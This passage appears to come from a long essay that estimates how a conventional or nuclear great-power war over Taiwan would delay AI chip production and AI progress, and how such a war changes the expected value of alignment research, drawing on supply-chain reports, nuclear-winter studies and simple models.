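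The processor also needs memory fast enough to supply it with data. Three companies dominate memory production, and two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, have fabs in South Korea. *Advanced packaging* then joins the processor and the memory on a shared base with very dense wiring. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, as particularly important for AI chips. Contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron put the finished packages into servers.

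A shortage at any stage holds up the rest. In 2026, TechSpot reported that TSMC had $1 billion worth of finished iPhone processors waiting because Apple could not get enough memory. A war that closed South Korea's ports could therefore hold up AI chips even if Taiwan's fabs kept running.

Estimates of Taiwan's share of chipmaking depend on which chips they count. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that in 2024 Taiwan had 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, which calculate rather than store data. *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, by the New York Times reporter Mickle, gives 90% for high-end chips. The higher figure is probably more accurate for AI, because some of the capacity elsewhere belongs to Intel, which uses its fabs mostly for its own processors. According to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026),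 TSMC's plants in Taiwan do nearly all leading-edge fabrication and packaging. *Driving Generative AI Innovation*, by the chip industry's trade association SEMI, quotes a market-research estimate that Taiwan accounts for 90% of AI server shipments.

TSMC's plant in Arizona could make up some of the loss. Semafor's *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (2025) reported that the company planned to open another plant there sooner than expected. But Arizona's output is still far too small to replace Taiwan's, and Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs* says TSMC's customers cannot get the same capacity there. In a war, the Arizona chips would also be of little use for AI until someone packaged them outside Taiwan.

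The LessWrong post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* calculates how an invasion would affect the American lead. It assumes that fabs in the United States and China could together supply at most about 10% of the former world market. This gives a rough sense of scale, but it is one amateur's assumption and leaves out Samsung's fabs in South Korea.

Samsung and Intel are the obvious alternatives to TSMC, but engineers would have to rework a chip designed for TSMC before either could make it. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* found in 2023 that these three companies were the only ones making logic chips below 10 nanometres at commercial scale. (The nanometre figure is a label for a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations.) *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from CSET, a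 Georgetown University research centre, points out that one manufacturer's logic chips are not direct substitutes for another's.

Skilled people are as hard to replace as machines. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason say that the most advanced lithography machines might not work properly for even a day without someone managing them. Much of what TSMC's engineers know is *tacit knowledge*, learned on the job and hard to write down. A company that bought identical machines would still have to learn how to get a good *yield*, a high proportion of working chips.

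### What a war over Taiwan would stop

Bloomberg Economics modelled a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a war between China and the United States. In a blockade, the world loses access to Taiwan's chips, and production of advanced electronics such as smartphones falls by 60%. In a war, it falls by 75% outside China, because sanctions, closed shipping routes and the loss of Taiwanese materials and packaging also hamper factories elsewhere. The model assumes that factories' output falls in line with their chip supply, since a phone or a server is useless if it lacks one essential part. World GDP is 9.6% lower after a year of war.

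Taiwan's fabs could stop production without a direct hit. Chinese cyberattacks might cut off their power, a blockade would keep out their supplies, and engineers might refuse to come to work during a siege. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out that China could also easily destroy the fabs with missiles, without invading.

How long the shortage lasted would depend on whether Taiwan still had its fabs and engineers. Bloomberg Economics thinks the fighting might last only a few months, although it models a full year for simplicity. Production could resume fairly soon after a blockade that left the fabs undamaged and the engineers still in Taiwan, but if missiles had destroyed the fabs, the shortage would continue long after a ceasefire.

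A war could also reduce the money available for AI. Bloomberg Economics warns that American share prices and investment depend heavily on optimism about AI, so the loss of Taiwan's fabs could set off a larger crash than its model predicts. Companies might then cancel data centres that they could still have found chips for. A government that considered AI vital to the war could replace some of the lost funding.

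### Estimates from 20 months to 15 years

Published estimates of how long it would take to make up for the loss of Taiwan range from less than two years to fifteen. They differ mainly because they measure different things.

The shortest estimate is 20 months, which *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives as the time other companies would need to catch up with TSMC. The post takes this number from a report it links to but does not name, and does not explain how it was calculated. Read literally, it is the time a competitor would need to make chips as good as TSMC's, but not necessarily as many.

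Having older chip technology would not by itself set AI back much. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* calculates that the computing power per dollar of Nvidia's best chips rose by about 27% a year between its 2020 and 2023 generations. At that rate, chips 20 months out of date provide about two thirds as much computing power for the same money. Developers could manage with enough of these chips, but after the loss of Taiwan they could not buy that many.

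Other estimates include the time needed to restore the supply. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome inspired missile protection* reports an expert's warning that one well-placed Chinese missile could make new iPhones unavailable for three years.

The phrase "a handful of years" comes from an online exchange about the 2043 paper. A reader thought the paper overstated TSMC's importance, since Samsung seemed to be only about one generation behind and Nvidia had recently used Samsung for its best chips. The person who replied agreed that advanced AI was possible without TSMC but listed what would have to happen first. Nvidia would have to bid for Samsung's capacity, and Samsung would have to find out which contracts it could break. Engineers at both companies would then have to adapt the designs, make new photomasks and fix early faults. Finally, somebody would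 have to build new fabs for all of TSMC's other customers, while investors might fear that the war would spread.

The reply also pointed out that the effect depends on when the war happens. In 2023, Apple could have outbid Nvidia for Samsung's fabs. In a later AI boom, Nvidia might be rich enough to outbid anyone but already be using Samsung's fabs as well as TSMC's, so it would have no spare capacity to move to. The prediction about Nvidia's wealth has largely come true. Epoch AI puts its gross margin at 70% to 75%, so Nvidia could now pay far more for fab capacity than most phone or car companies could. Production of AI chips would probably recover sooner than production of other advanced chips, leaving less capacity for phone chips.

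The longest estimate, from a 2022 post introducing a podcast about Taiwan's chip industry, is that world microprocessor production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". The post assumes that a war or an embargo destroys the whole industry, including Taiwanese suppliers whose materials Samsung and Intel need, and that replacing it would cost trillions of dollars. One of the podcast's guests thought that building fabs elsewhere would take a few years at best, and that without Taiwanese engineers the new fabs would struggle to get good yields, leaving the world at least a decade behind.

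Losing Taiwan's fabs would not by itself set chip production back to the level of the early 2000s. Bloomberg Economics estimates that 38% of the capacity for the most advanced logic chips was outside Taiwan in 2024, and those fabs make far better chips than anyone could then. Production could fall that far only if those fabs also stopped, and stayed closed because nobody could replace the missing Taiwanese materials. Money is also less of an obstacle than it was in 2022, since Epoch AI expects that total capital spending on AI may soon exceed $1 trillion a year. Lithography machines and people who know how to run a fab would be scarcer.

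If a war destroyed Taiwan's chip factories but spared those in South Korea and the United States, a severe shortage of AI chips lasting two to five years seems more plausible than a much shorter or longer one. It would probably last closer to two years if many of the engineers escaped and closer to five if they did not. Nobody has published a detailed model of how a war would affect the supply of AI chips in particular, so this range is only a judgement.

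### The chips developers already have

AI development could continue during a shortage of new chips, because closing a fab does not shut down any data centre. Developers would lose most of their supply of new chips but keep those already installed. They could go on running their models, training new ones of about the same size and looking for better algorithms.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers' compute normally grows 3.3-fold a year and that better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective every year. The two growth rates multiply, so their contributions to progress are proportional to their natural logarithms, which are 1.19 for compute and 1.10 for algorithms. Algorithms therefore account for 1.10 / (1.19 + 1.10), or about 48%, of progress.

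If a war stopped compute from growing but algorithms kept improving as before, AI progress would continue at about 48% of its usual rate. A 20-month halt in the chip supply would therefore set developers back by only about ten months, since they would still make about ten months' worth of normal progress during it.

Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need compute to test them. With frozen compute, researchers could run as many experiments as they did just before the war, but they could not keep making them larger. If H is the length of the halt and *a* is the speed of algorithmic progress as a fraction of its normal speed, then

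delay = H × (1 − 0.48*a*)

| Halt in new chips | Algorithms improve at normal speed | At half speed | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 10 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| 5 years | 2.6 years | 3.8 years | 5 years |
| 15 years | 7.8 years | 11.4 years | 15 years |

The left-hand column becomes less believable as the halt gets longer. Researchers might keep up their usual pace for a year or two by working through ideas they had not yet had time to test, but they are unlikely to do so for fifteen years on the same machines. Even for a short halt, the formula assumes that better algorithms can fully make up for a lack of compute. If some abilities appear only in larger systems, the delay would be longer.

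The table also assumes that no new chips arrive. If the supply instead fell to a quarter of its pre-war rate and stayed there, developers' compute would grow by half in 20 months, when it would normally have grown more than sevenfold. The delay would fall from ten months to about eight if algorithms kept improving at their normal speed. The new chips would help only a little because developers normally depend on buying many more.

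Developers could also shift existing chips to research. A company that used 40% of its chips for research and 60% to serve customers could move half of the customer chips to research, raising research's share of its compute to 70%. That gain would equal five or six months of normal growth. The company would lose revenue and could do this only once, but a wartime government might insist on it.

War damage and wear would have the opposite effect. If missiles or saboteurs destroyed half of the installed chips while the fabs were still working, developers could replace them in about seven months at the normal growth rate. If the fabs were closed, the loss would last until they reopened. Chips also wear out. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, only about a fifth would be left after fifteen years, which would add about eight months to the delays in the bottom row.

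The delay from a war would also depend on how close developers already were to advanced AI. If they were six months away at their usual pace, freezing compute would stretch that to about twelve and a half months, assuming normal progress on algorithms. Alignment researchers would then gain only about half a year, even if the fabs stayed closed for a decade.

### The Iran war as a test

A war has already disrupted part of the AI supply chain. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and most shipping stopped using the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. In April, a writer at Epoch AI asked what would happen to AI if the strait stayed closed for many more months.

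The closure had cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers. Gas prices had risen about 70% in Europe and Asia. Iran had also attacked Amazon and Oracle data centres in the Gulf, disrupting some of Amazon's services, and had threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a huge AI data centre under construction for OpenAI.

Taiwan and South Korea each get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, and fabs use a lot of it. TSMC alone used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, but Epoch AI calculated that the company's electricity bill that year was less than 3% of its revenue. For a chip that Nvidia sells for $40,000, Nvidia pays its suppliers about $10,000, and TSMC spends about $5,000 on manufacturing. Electricity is a small part of that $5,000, so its price would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production.

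The same reasoning applied to helium. Hospitals need it for scanners and laboratories for magnets, but chipmakers can pay more than either. South Korea also said it had enough in reserve to last through June. The analysis concluded that chipmakers would very likely get what they needed and that even a long closure would not derail the growth of AI compute.

It expected more trouble elsewhere. Companies might cancel some planned data centres in Europe and Asia if higher energy prices raised their total costs by 10% to 20%. American data centres were safer, because the country's gas export terminals were already working at full capacity, so foreign buyers could not drive up the domestic price. The largest direct effect might be a loss of investment from the Gulf states, which put tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, though this is only a few per cent of total AI spending.

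The main prediction held at least into the summer. The war had not ended by mid-June, despite a ceasefire in April. *FinanceHarness* (2026), a paper on software for automated financial research, gives TSMC's second-quarter revenue as $40.2 billion and its operating margin as 60.3%. TSMC's management also raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth to slightly above 40%, and its planned capital spending to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Management would probably not have raised them if the company could not get enough power or helium.

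These results test only part of the analysis. Advanced chips take months to make, so TSMC must have started making some of the ones it sold in the second quarter before energy became expensive. The raised forecast is better evidence, because it covers the rest of the year. But TSMC's results show little about cancelled data centres in Europe or investment from the Gulf, where Epoch AI thought the danger was greater.

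The Iran war is weak evidence about a war between the United States and China. It made some chipmaking inputs scarcer and more expensive, but chipmakers could outbid other customers for them. In a war over Taiwan, the fabs themselves might close, and buyers could not get new chips from them at any price. A blockade would also prevent gas tankers from reaching Taiwan, whatever TSMC offered to pay. The Epoch AI analysis allowed for this kind of difference by limiting its conclusion to a conflict that did not escalate dramatically or spread.

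The Iranian case is more useful as evidence about indirect effects. It suggests that a distant war that only raised energy prices would barely slow AI, even if it lasted for months. It also shows that governments at war will attack commercial data centres. Iran's attacks did little harm to AI because few AI data centres are in the Gulf. China could attack many targets that matter more to AI.

### Which side would keep more compute

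A war over Taiwan would cut both sides off from TSMC, but the loss might hurt one of them more. If one side gained a large advantage in compute, that would affect how much time its developers could spend on safety.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives reasons to expect the United States to stay ahead of China. American companies start with far more chips. China also depends on foreign chips, and the United States would almost certainly stop selling to it and crack down on smuggling. American companies would still have the chips made in Arizona and whatever Intel could make. The post presents this conclusion as tentative and calls for proper modeling.

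*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that China could be better placed. An invasion would cut the West off from new AI chips, while China's investment in its own chip industry would help it withstand the shock and perhaps overtake other countries. The war scenario by Bloomberg Economics gives this view some support, with manufacturers in China facing a 30% shortfall in chips while production in chip-dependent industries outside China falls by 65% to 75%. But these figures cover chips of every kind, and China is strongest in the older ones used in cars and household appliances.

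China's AI chips are a weaker point. According to Lawfare, the country's rapid expansion of domestic chip production had met with mixed success by August 2025. Older chips could still train a leading model, though Yadav and Reason estimate that this might cost up to 20 times as much as using the newest ones, and perhaps less than 10 times. A determined government could pay that if it had enough chips and electricity.

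The balance would therefore depend on how fast each side could add to its stock of compute. As an invented example, suppose American developers have 10 units and add 1 a year during the war, while Chinese developers have 1 unit and add 2 a year. China would need nine years to catch up. If China instead doubled its additions every year, from 2 units to 4 and then 8, it would have 15 units after three years and the United States would have 13. A large stock gives a lasting lead only over a rival whose production grows slowly.

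Capturing Taiwan's fabs could give China a much faster start. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports results from *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game about competition to build advanced AI. In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and Chinese forces then seized TSMC's fabs. This set Western companies back significantly and sometimes helped China, if it managed to restart production. Players and organisers decide what happens in the game, so it cannot show whether China could restart production in reality.

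Defense Priorities, an American think tank, argues that China could not restart the fabs because the United States and its allies control vital supplies and would withhold them. Yadav and Reason think that China might be able to use the fabs if enough engineers stayed and cooperated and supplies kept coming, but that it probably could not keep them at the leading edge indefinitely without ASML's newest machines.

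Taiwan could also make the fabs useless to an invader. Yadav and Reason doubt that Taiwan would blow up the fabs, since this would ruin its economy and probably not deter China. They find sabotage more credible. Workers could contaminate the mirrors inside the lithography machines, damage the photomasks or tamper with the chemicals. If Taiwan held out long enough, its allies might evacuate the most important of TSMC's roughly 73,000 employees to Japan or South Korea. That would make it harder for China to use the fabs and could help other countries replace them sooner.

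Either side might also attack the other's remaining fabs. If China disabled American fabs with cyberattacks and the United States retaliated in kind, neither country would be making advanced chips. The United States' larger stock of chips would then be a greater advantage, provided its data centres survived.

A peace settlement could change the balance again. The LessWrong post suggests that China might use a blockade, or the fabs if they survived, to bargain for looser export controls or access to TSMC's or ASML's technology. American leaders who did not expect advanced AI soon might consider this a minor concession for peace, and some might even welcome the new market for American companies.

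## Whether AI development would resume after a nuclear war

A nuclear war could kill the engineers who would otherwise rebuild the chip factories, and it could cause famine in countries that took no part in the fighting. How much of the AI industry survived would depend on how many weapons the two sides used and where they aimed them.

### Three sizes of war

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, proposes several war scenarios for scientists to model, including a regional exchange of 150 warheads, a moderate exchange of 400, and an exchange of 2,000 between major nuclear powers.

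A *regional exchange*, such as one between India and Pakistan, would do little direct damage to AI development, because neither country makes advanced chips or trains the leading models. Pakistan is not a great power, so this would not be a great-power war, but much of the evidence about the climate effects of nuclear war comes from studies of this scenario.

In a limited nuclear exchange, each side might aim mostly at bases, ports and missile silos. The explosions could destroy Taiwan's chip factories, and an electromagnetic pulse could disable power grids and data centres far away. Most AI researchers would survive unless the attackers also hit cities.

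A *full exchange* would destroy the large cities of every country involved. Many AI company staff work in a few of these cities, such as San Francisco, London and Beijing, so most of the people who know how to build a leading model might die. Data centres are more spread out, but many of those left standing would have no power.

Some of the chip industry might survive even a large nuclear war. The worst case in the best-known famine study has 4,400 warheads hitting the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. None hit Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands, so TSMC, Samsung and ASML would still have their main buildings. But they would lack German mirrors, Japanese chemicals and American design software, and Taiwan and South Korea import most of their fuel and much of their food. If the war began over Taiwan, the fabs there would probably be damaged or destroyed.

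### Smoke and famine

Burning cities produce soot, which absorbs sunlight. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay up for years, because it doesn't rain there and sunlight heats the soot and lifts it higher. The ground below becomes colder, darker and drier. In the extreme case, a *nuclear winter*, crops fail across most of the world.

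*How an India-Pakistan nuclear war could start—and have global consequences* (Robock, Toon and colleagues, 2019) describes an imagined war in 2025. Terrorists kill many members of India's government, Indian tanks enter Pakistan, and Pakistani generals respond with small nuclear weapons. Within a week, the two countries have struck 250 targets in cities. The attacks kill 50 to 125 million people and send 16 to 37 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, depending on whether the larger weapons yield 15, 50 or 100 kilotons. A war between the United States and Russia could produce 150 million tonnes of soot, enough to keep temperatures below freezing even in summer.

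The scenario assumes that India and Pakistan would each have about 250 warheads by 2025, but *India and Pakistan Remind Us We Need to Stop the Risk* (Robock and Xia, 2025) reports that they had about 170 each.

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites Xia and colleagues' (2022) estimates of the resulting famine. Xia and colleagues combined climate results with models of crops and fisheries to calculate how many people each country could feed.

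| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons on cities | Killed directly | Starved by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 million tonnes | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
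| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

World crop production, measured in calories, falls by 7% over the first five years in the mildest case. In the worst case, it is down by about 90% in the third and fourth years.

The death estimates in the table depend heavily on how people respond. They assume that countries stop trading food, have used up their stores, and give people half of the grain they now feed to animals. If people ate all of that grain, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. But Robock and Xia estimate more than six billion deaths from a war between the United States and Russia, assuming that farmers carry on as before. Preliminary work by ALLFED, a group that studies food supply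 in disasters, suggests that rationing and similar measures could triple the food available in the worst case, provided that power grids and transport still work.

The worst case's 4,400 warheads may also be too many. The largest war scenario that the National Academies propose has fewer than half as many. Some earlier studies assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, but the National Academies committee thinks it would more likely fire about half.

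Hunger could damage the AI industry even in countries that weren't bombed. In the scenario with 27 million tonnes of soot, food production falls by between 30% and 86% in the United States, China and the other nuclear powers at middle and high northern latitudes. It falls by less than 10% in India, Pakistan and Israel, not counting local destruction. South Korea, a main source of AI memory, is about as far north as much of the United States, so its food production might also fall sharply.

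### How high the soot would rise

Scientists disagree about how much of the soot would reach the stratosphere. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo, Koo and colleagues, 2018), a study from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the 5 million that earlier studies had assumed, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain soon removed it. Cooling was slight and mostly confined to the Arctic.

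When the Los Alamos team instead started its climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot at a height of 9 to 13 kilometres, the cooling was similar to what earlier studies had found. The two sides therefore agree fairly well about the effect of soot already high up. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces their disagreement to how they treat the source of the soot and the kind of fire they expect. A *firestorm*, in which many fires merge and draw in air from all sides, sends up a much stronger column of smoke than a line of fire moving with the wind.

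Supporters of the nuclear winter theory replied that Los Alamos had modelled the wrong kind of fire. The simulated area was more like a suburb than a city, the winds were too strong, and the simulation ran for only 40 minutes. It also left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses, which helps smoke rise.

Simulations at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, produced both results, depending on the amount of fuel. Wagman, Lundquist, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, found no global cooling if 10 kilograms of material burned per square metre. If 160 kilograms burned per square metre, in 100 simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations.

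Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for a modern city. The National Academies point out that building materials have changed since the great urban fires of the past, and that little is known about how rubble burns. Their committee did no modelling, left out radioactive fallout, and largely avoided saying which studies it found more credible. Brian Toon, one of the scientists who predict severe effects, also acknowledges the uncertainty. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture he was due to give at Stanford, describes deaths from environmental changes as difficult to predict and deaths from blast and burns as relatively easy to calculate.

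Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories doubt it. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in playing down the danger, because the prospect of climatic disaster makes a nuclear first strike a less credible strategy. Some of the university scientists also use their results to argue for disarmament. These motives are a reason to want independent checks, but they are not evidence about how high smoke would rise.

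Much of the newer research does not settle the question either, because it assumes that the soot reaches the stratosphere. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*, describes a University of Exeter study in which a war on the border between Ukraine and Russia puts 5 million tonnes of soot there. The study predicts about six years of disrupted climate, with average cooling of around 1 °C in the northern hemisphere and up to 5 °C in Russia. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses earlier simulations with 5 and 150 million tonnes, and estimates thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer even after the smaller war. A United Nations panel is expected to report on the wider subject in 2027.

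The dispute over how much soot would reach the stratosphere matters most for AI development after a full nuclear exchange. If little soot reached it, countries that stayed out of the war could keep their industries and continue the research. If a great deal did, many of those countries would suffer famine too.

### Could a nuclear war kill everyone?

In the worst case in the famine table, about a billion of the study's 6.7 billion people survive, which is roughly how many people were alive in 1800. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken humanity's ability to respond to other threats. They also report that some scholars expect a few human populations to survive even a far more extreme shock, an asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs.

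Estimates of the risk vary enormously. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in 1,000. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2100 was 0.074% among *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of prediction, and 0.55% among experts on the subject. The forum post arguing that the danger has been exaggerated puts the risk at about six in a trillion per year, which is less than one in a billion by 2100.

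Ord's figure covers more than extinction, but that cannot explain why the superforecasters' estimate is more than a million times as high as the forum post's. The post assumes that the chance of extinction would be only one in a million even if the world produced too little food to feed everyone. This figure is based on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. A reader objected that this is the risk in an ordinary year, and that a year when most harvests fail could be far more dangerous.

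Another reader argued that nobody understands nuclear war well enough to justify such a small number. If there is a 10% chance that the true risk is above 0.001%, the average risk is at least 0.0001%, however small it is in the other 90% of cases. The author replied that, for the superforecasters to be right, the model would have to be missing 99.9998% of the risk. The reader did not find this surprising, because banks' models before 2008 gave almost no chance to the mortgage losses that soon followed. However, people are bad at telling a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million, so the forecasters' answers could also be much too high.

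The trustee needs to know the chance of extinction if a nuclear war happens. If such a war has an even chance of happening by 2100, the superforecasters' figure implies about a 1 in 700 chance that it would cause extinction, and the experts' figure implies about 1 in 90. If AI development never resumed, it would more likely be because the survivors failed to rebuild than because humanity went extinct.

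### What survivors would start with

In 2020, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez concluded that a collapse of civilisation was very unlikely to lead to extinction within a few decades, even if 90% of people died, infrastructure broke down and the climate changed. Survivors could live for a time on leftover food and goods while they learned to farm. She left open whether people would regain modern technology.

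The philosopher William MacAskill is fairly optimistic about that too. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that survivors would not have to repeat the long history of invention, because they would still have highly bred crops, libraries, and machines to take apart and copy.

Bombed cities have recovered surprisingly quickly. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that after the Second World War, a typical bombed Japanese city regained its former size relative to the others within about 15 years. Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their earlier paths of growth.

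But Davis and Weinstein measured population, and a city can regain its people without regaining an industry that is hard to rebuild. The Japanese cities also had help from the rest of the country, which still had working farms, railways and a government. Japan could soon buy food, fuel and machines from abroad, including from an undamaged United States. A great power might recover in a similar way from a limited exchange if its trading partners were intact. After a full exchange, there might be no country left that could sell it machine tools.

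Surviving regions could keep much of modern life and still be unable to make chips. Australia and New Zealand are among the countries most likely to have enough food after a large war. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself in a nuclear winter and assumes, as a worst case, that all its trade ends, even with Australia. New Zealand might then still have universities and hydroelectric power. But it has no fabs for advanced chips, and its five million people could not replace the thousands of specialised suppliers that such a fab depends on.

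After ten years without power or expert care, even a surviving lithography machine might be useful mainly as something to study.

### Fuel and metal

As Vinge noted, the most accessible fossil fuels are gone, and some people doubt that industrial civilisation could arise again without them. Early miners dug coal from near the surface, and the first oil wells were shallow. Much of what remains is deeper or in remote places, and extracting it takes machines that need fuel. MacAskill considers this a real obstacle and a reason to leave the remaining accessible coal in the ground.

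By contrast, survivors could reuse refined steel, copper and aluminium from the ruins. Recycling aluminium takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to make it from ore. If nine in ten people died and the metal survived, there would be ten times as much metal per survivor.

The lack of easy fuel would be most serious if every region lost its electricity. A region with working dams could skip the age of coal. Elsewhere, people could begin with charcoal, water wheels and wind, then move on to small generators built from salvaged copper. This might take generations longer than it would with coal. The shortage would stop them permanently only if it made every such attempt fail.

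Advanced chips need only small amounts of most materials, but these must be extremely pure. Silicon is one of the most common elements on Earth, but purifying it, making the gases used in chipmaking, and polishing the mirrors for the chipmaking machines are separate industries with their own experts. A society could have plenty of steel and electricity for decades before it could support all of these industries.

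### How long until advanced chips?

Economic growth rates give a rough idea of how long recovery might take. An economy that has shrunk to 30% of its pre-war size and then grows by 7% a year needs about 18 years to regain that size. One that has shrunk to 5% and grows by 3% a year needs about a century.

About two centuries passed between James Watt's improved steam engine and the first microprocessor in 1971, and another half century before today's AI chips. Survivors rebuilding this technology would have instructions that the first inventors lacked, but they might have less fuel and fewer people to spare from farming.

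Nobody has modelled how long the chip industry would take to recover from a nuclear war, so the ranges below are judgements based on these comparisons and on the two to five years suggested earlier for a conventional war over Taiwan.

| War | Time until somebody can again make chips as good as today's |
|---|---|
| Regional exchange | No interruption, or up to 5 years if famine and economic crisis spread |
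| Limited exchange between great powers | 3 to 20 years |
| Full exchange, with some industrial regions still working | 20 to 100 years |
| Full exchange, with no industrial region still working | 100 to 1,000 years or more, perhaps never |

If Los Alamos is right about soot, the outcome in the third row would be the more likely result of a full nuclear exchange. The outcome in the fourth row would become a serious possibility if 150 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere.

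AI development could resume before chipmaking does if a country still had working data centres and enough electricity. Many companies have published models that anyone can download, and copies exist on computers all over the world, so survivors who found one would not have to start from scratch.

### Who would build AI, and what they would know

After a limited exchange, many of the same companies, or the governments that had taken them over, would probably develop AI. After a full exchange, the developers would more likely come from countries that had not been attacked and could still feed their people. Australia and Brazil are possibilities. India is another if it stayed out of the war, because it lies far enough south to lose less of its harvest and has many programmers and chip designers.

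Countries that resumed AI development after a nuclear war might have no rival close enough to race against, so they could take their time. But they would also be short of doctors, engineers and teachers. They might accept an unreliable AI system because they had nothing better, and few people there would have experience testing one.

Today's alignment papers would easily survive a regional or limited nuclear war, since copies exist in many countries. They would be less safe in a full-scale one. Hard disks often fail within a decade or two, and hardly anyone prints these papers. In 2020, the software company GitHub stored a copy of much of the world's public code on long-lasting film in an Arctic mine, but nearly all alignment work on large language models is more recent. AI companies' unpublished research would exist only on their own computers.

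The researchers would be at greater risk than their papers. Many live in or near San Francisco and London, which would be likely targets in a full nuclear exchange. Those who survived might spend years growing food, and after half a century hardly anyone would remember how to run the experiments in practice. As with chipmaking, some of that knowledge is not written down.

Today's alignment methods could still apply after a long interruption, perhaps better than after the same number of years at peace. In a century of peace, developers would probably replace the current designs many times. A society recovering from war would have good reason to copy the last design it knew to work, which would make alignment research on that design relevant again. However, the surviving archives would contain far more about making AI capable than about making it safe, and people in a hurry might copy only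 the work on capabilities.

Preserving the research may therefore be worth something in its own right. Suppose that, after a full nuclear exchange, there is an 80% chance that someone eventually builds advanced AI, a 50% chance that today's alignment results survive until then, and a 50% chance that they still apply. The results would then have a 20% chance of being useful. If archivists stored durable copies in several southern countries and raised the chance of survival to 90%, that chance would rise to 36%.

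## How to weigh the chance of war when deciding on alignment work

A few probabilities are enough to estimate roughly how much a possible war changes the value of alignment work. The estimate also shows which disagreements matter. For example, funders' choice of projects may depend less on how likely they think a war is than on how useful they think today's research would be after one.

### A model of importance

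Let p be the chance that a great-power war happens before advanced AI, and let a unit of alignment work done today be worth 1 if no such war happens. If one does, it has one of three results.

| Result of the war | Chance, given war | Value of today's work |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | a | 0 |
| Long delay, of decades or more | d | s |
| Little delay, none, or faster progress | c | m |

The three chances add up to 1. The average value of the work, M, is

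M = (1 − p) + p(ds + cm)

Forecasts of war and of AI progress bear on p. The time needed to replace lost chip factories bears on d and c, and the prospects for recovery after a nuclear war bear on a and s.

Suppose a funder puts p at 20%. If war comes, the funder expects prevention with a chance of 5%, a long delay with 45% and little delay with 50%. Today's research would keep 40% of its value after a long delay. After little delay it would be worth 30% more than in peace, because fewer people would be doing such work. Then ds is 0.18, cm is 0.65, and

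M = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.97

The possibility of war takes about 3% off the value of alignment work.

A gloomier funder puts p at 40%, with chances of 20% for prevention, 60% for a long delay and 20% for little delay. This funder thinks research would keep only a tenth of its value after a long delay and exactly its peacetime value after a short one. Then

M = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.26 = 0.70

Even a 30% loss may not change what the gloomier funder supports. If alignment work in peacetime is worth twice as much as the next-best cause, it is still worth 1.4 times as much after the reduction. The advantage is a little larger than that, because a war would also harm the other cause. If that cause kept 80% of its value in a war, its M would be 0.92, and alignment work would be worth about 1.5 times as much.

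The next table shows how M depends on p and on ds + cm, the value of today's work if war comes first.

| ds + cm | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
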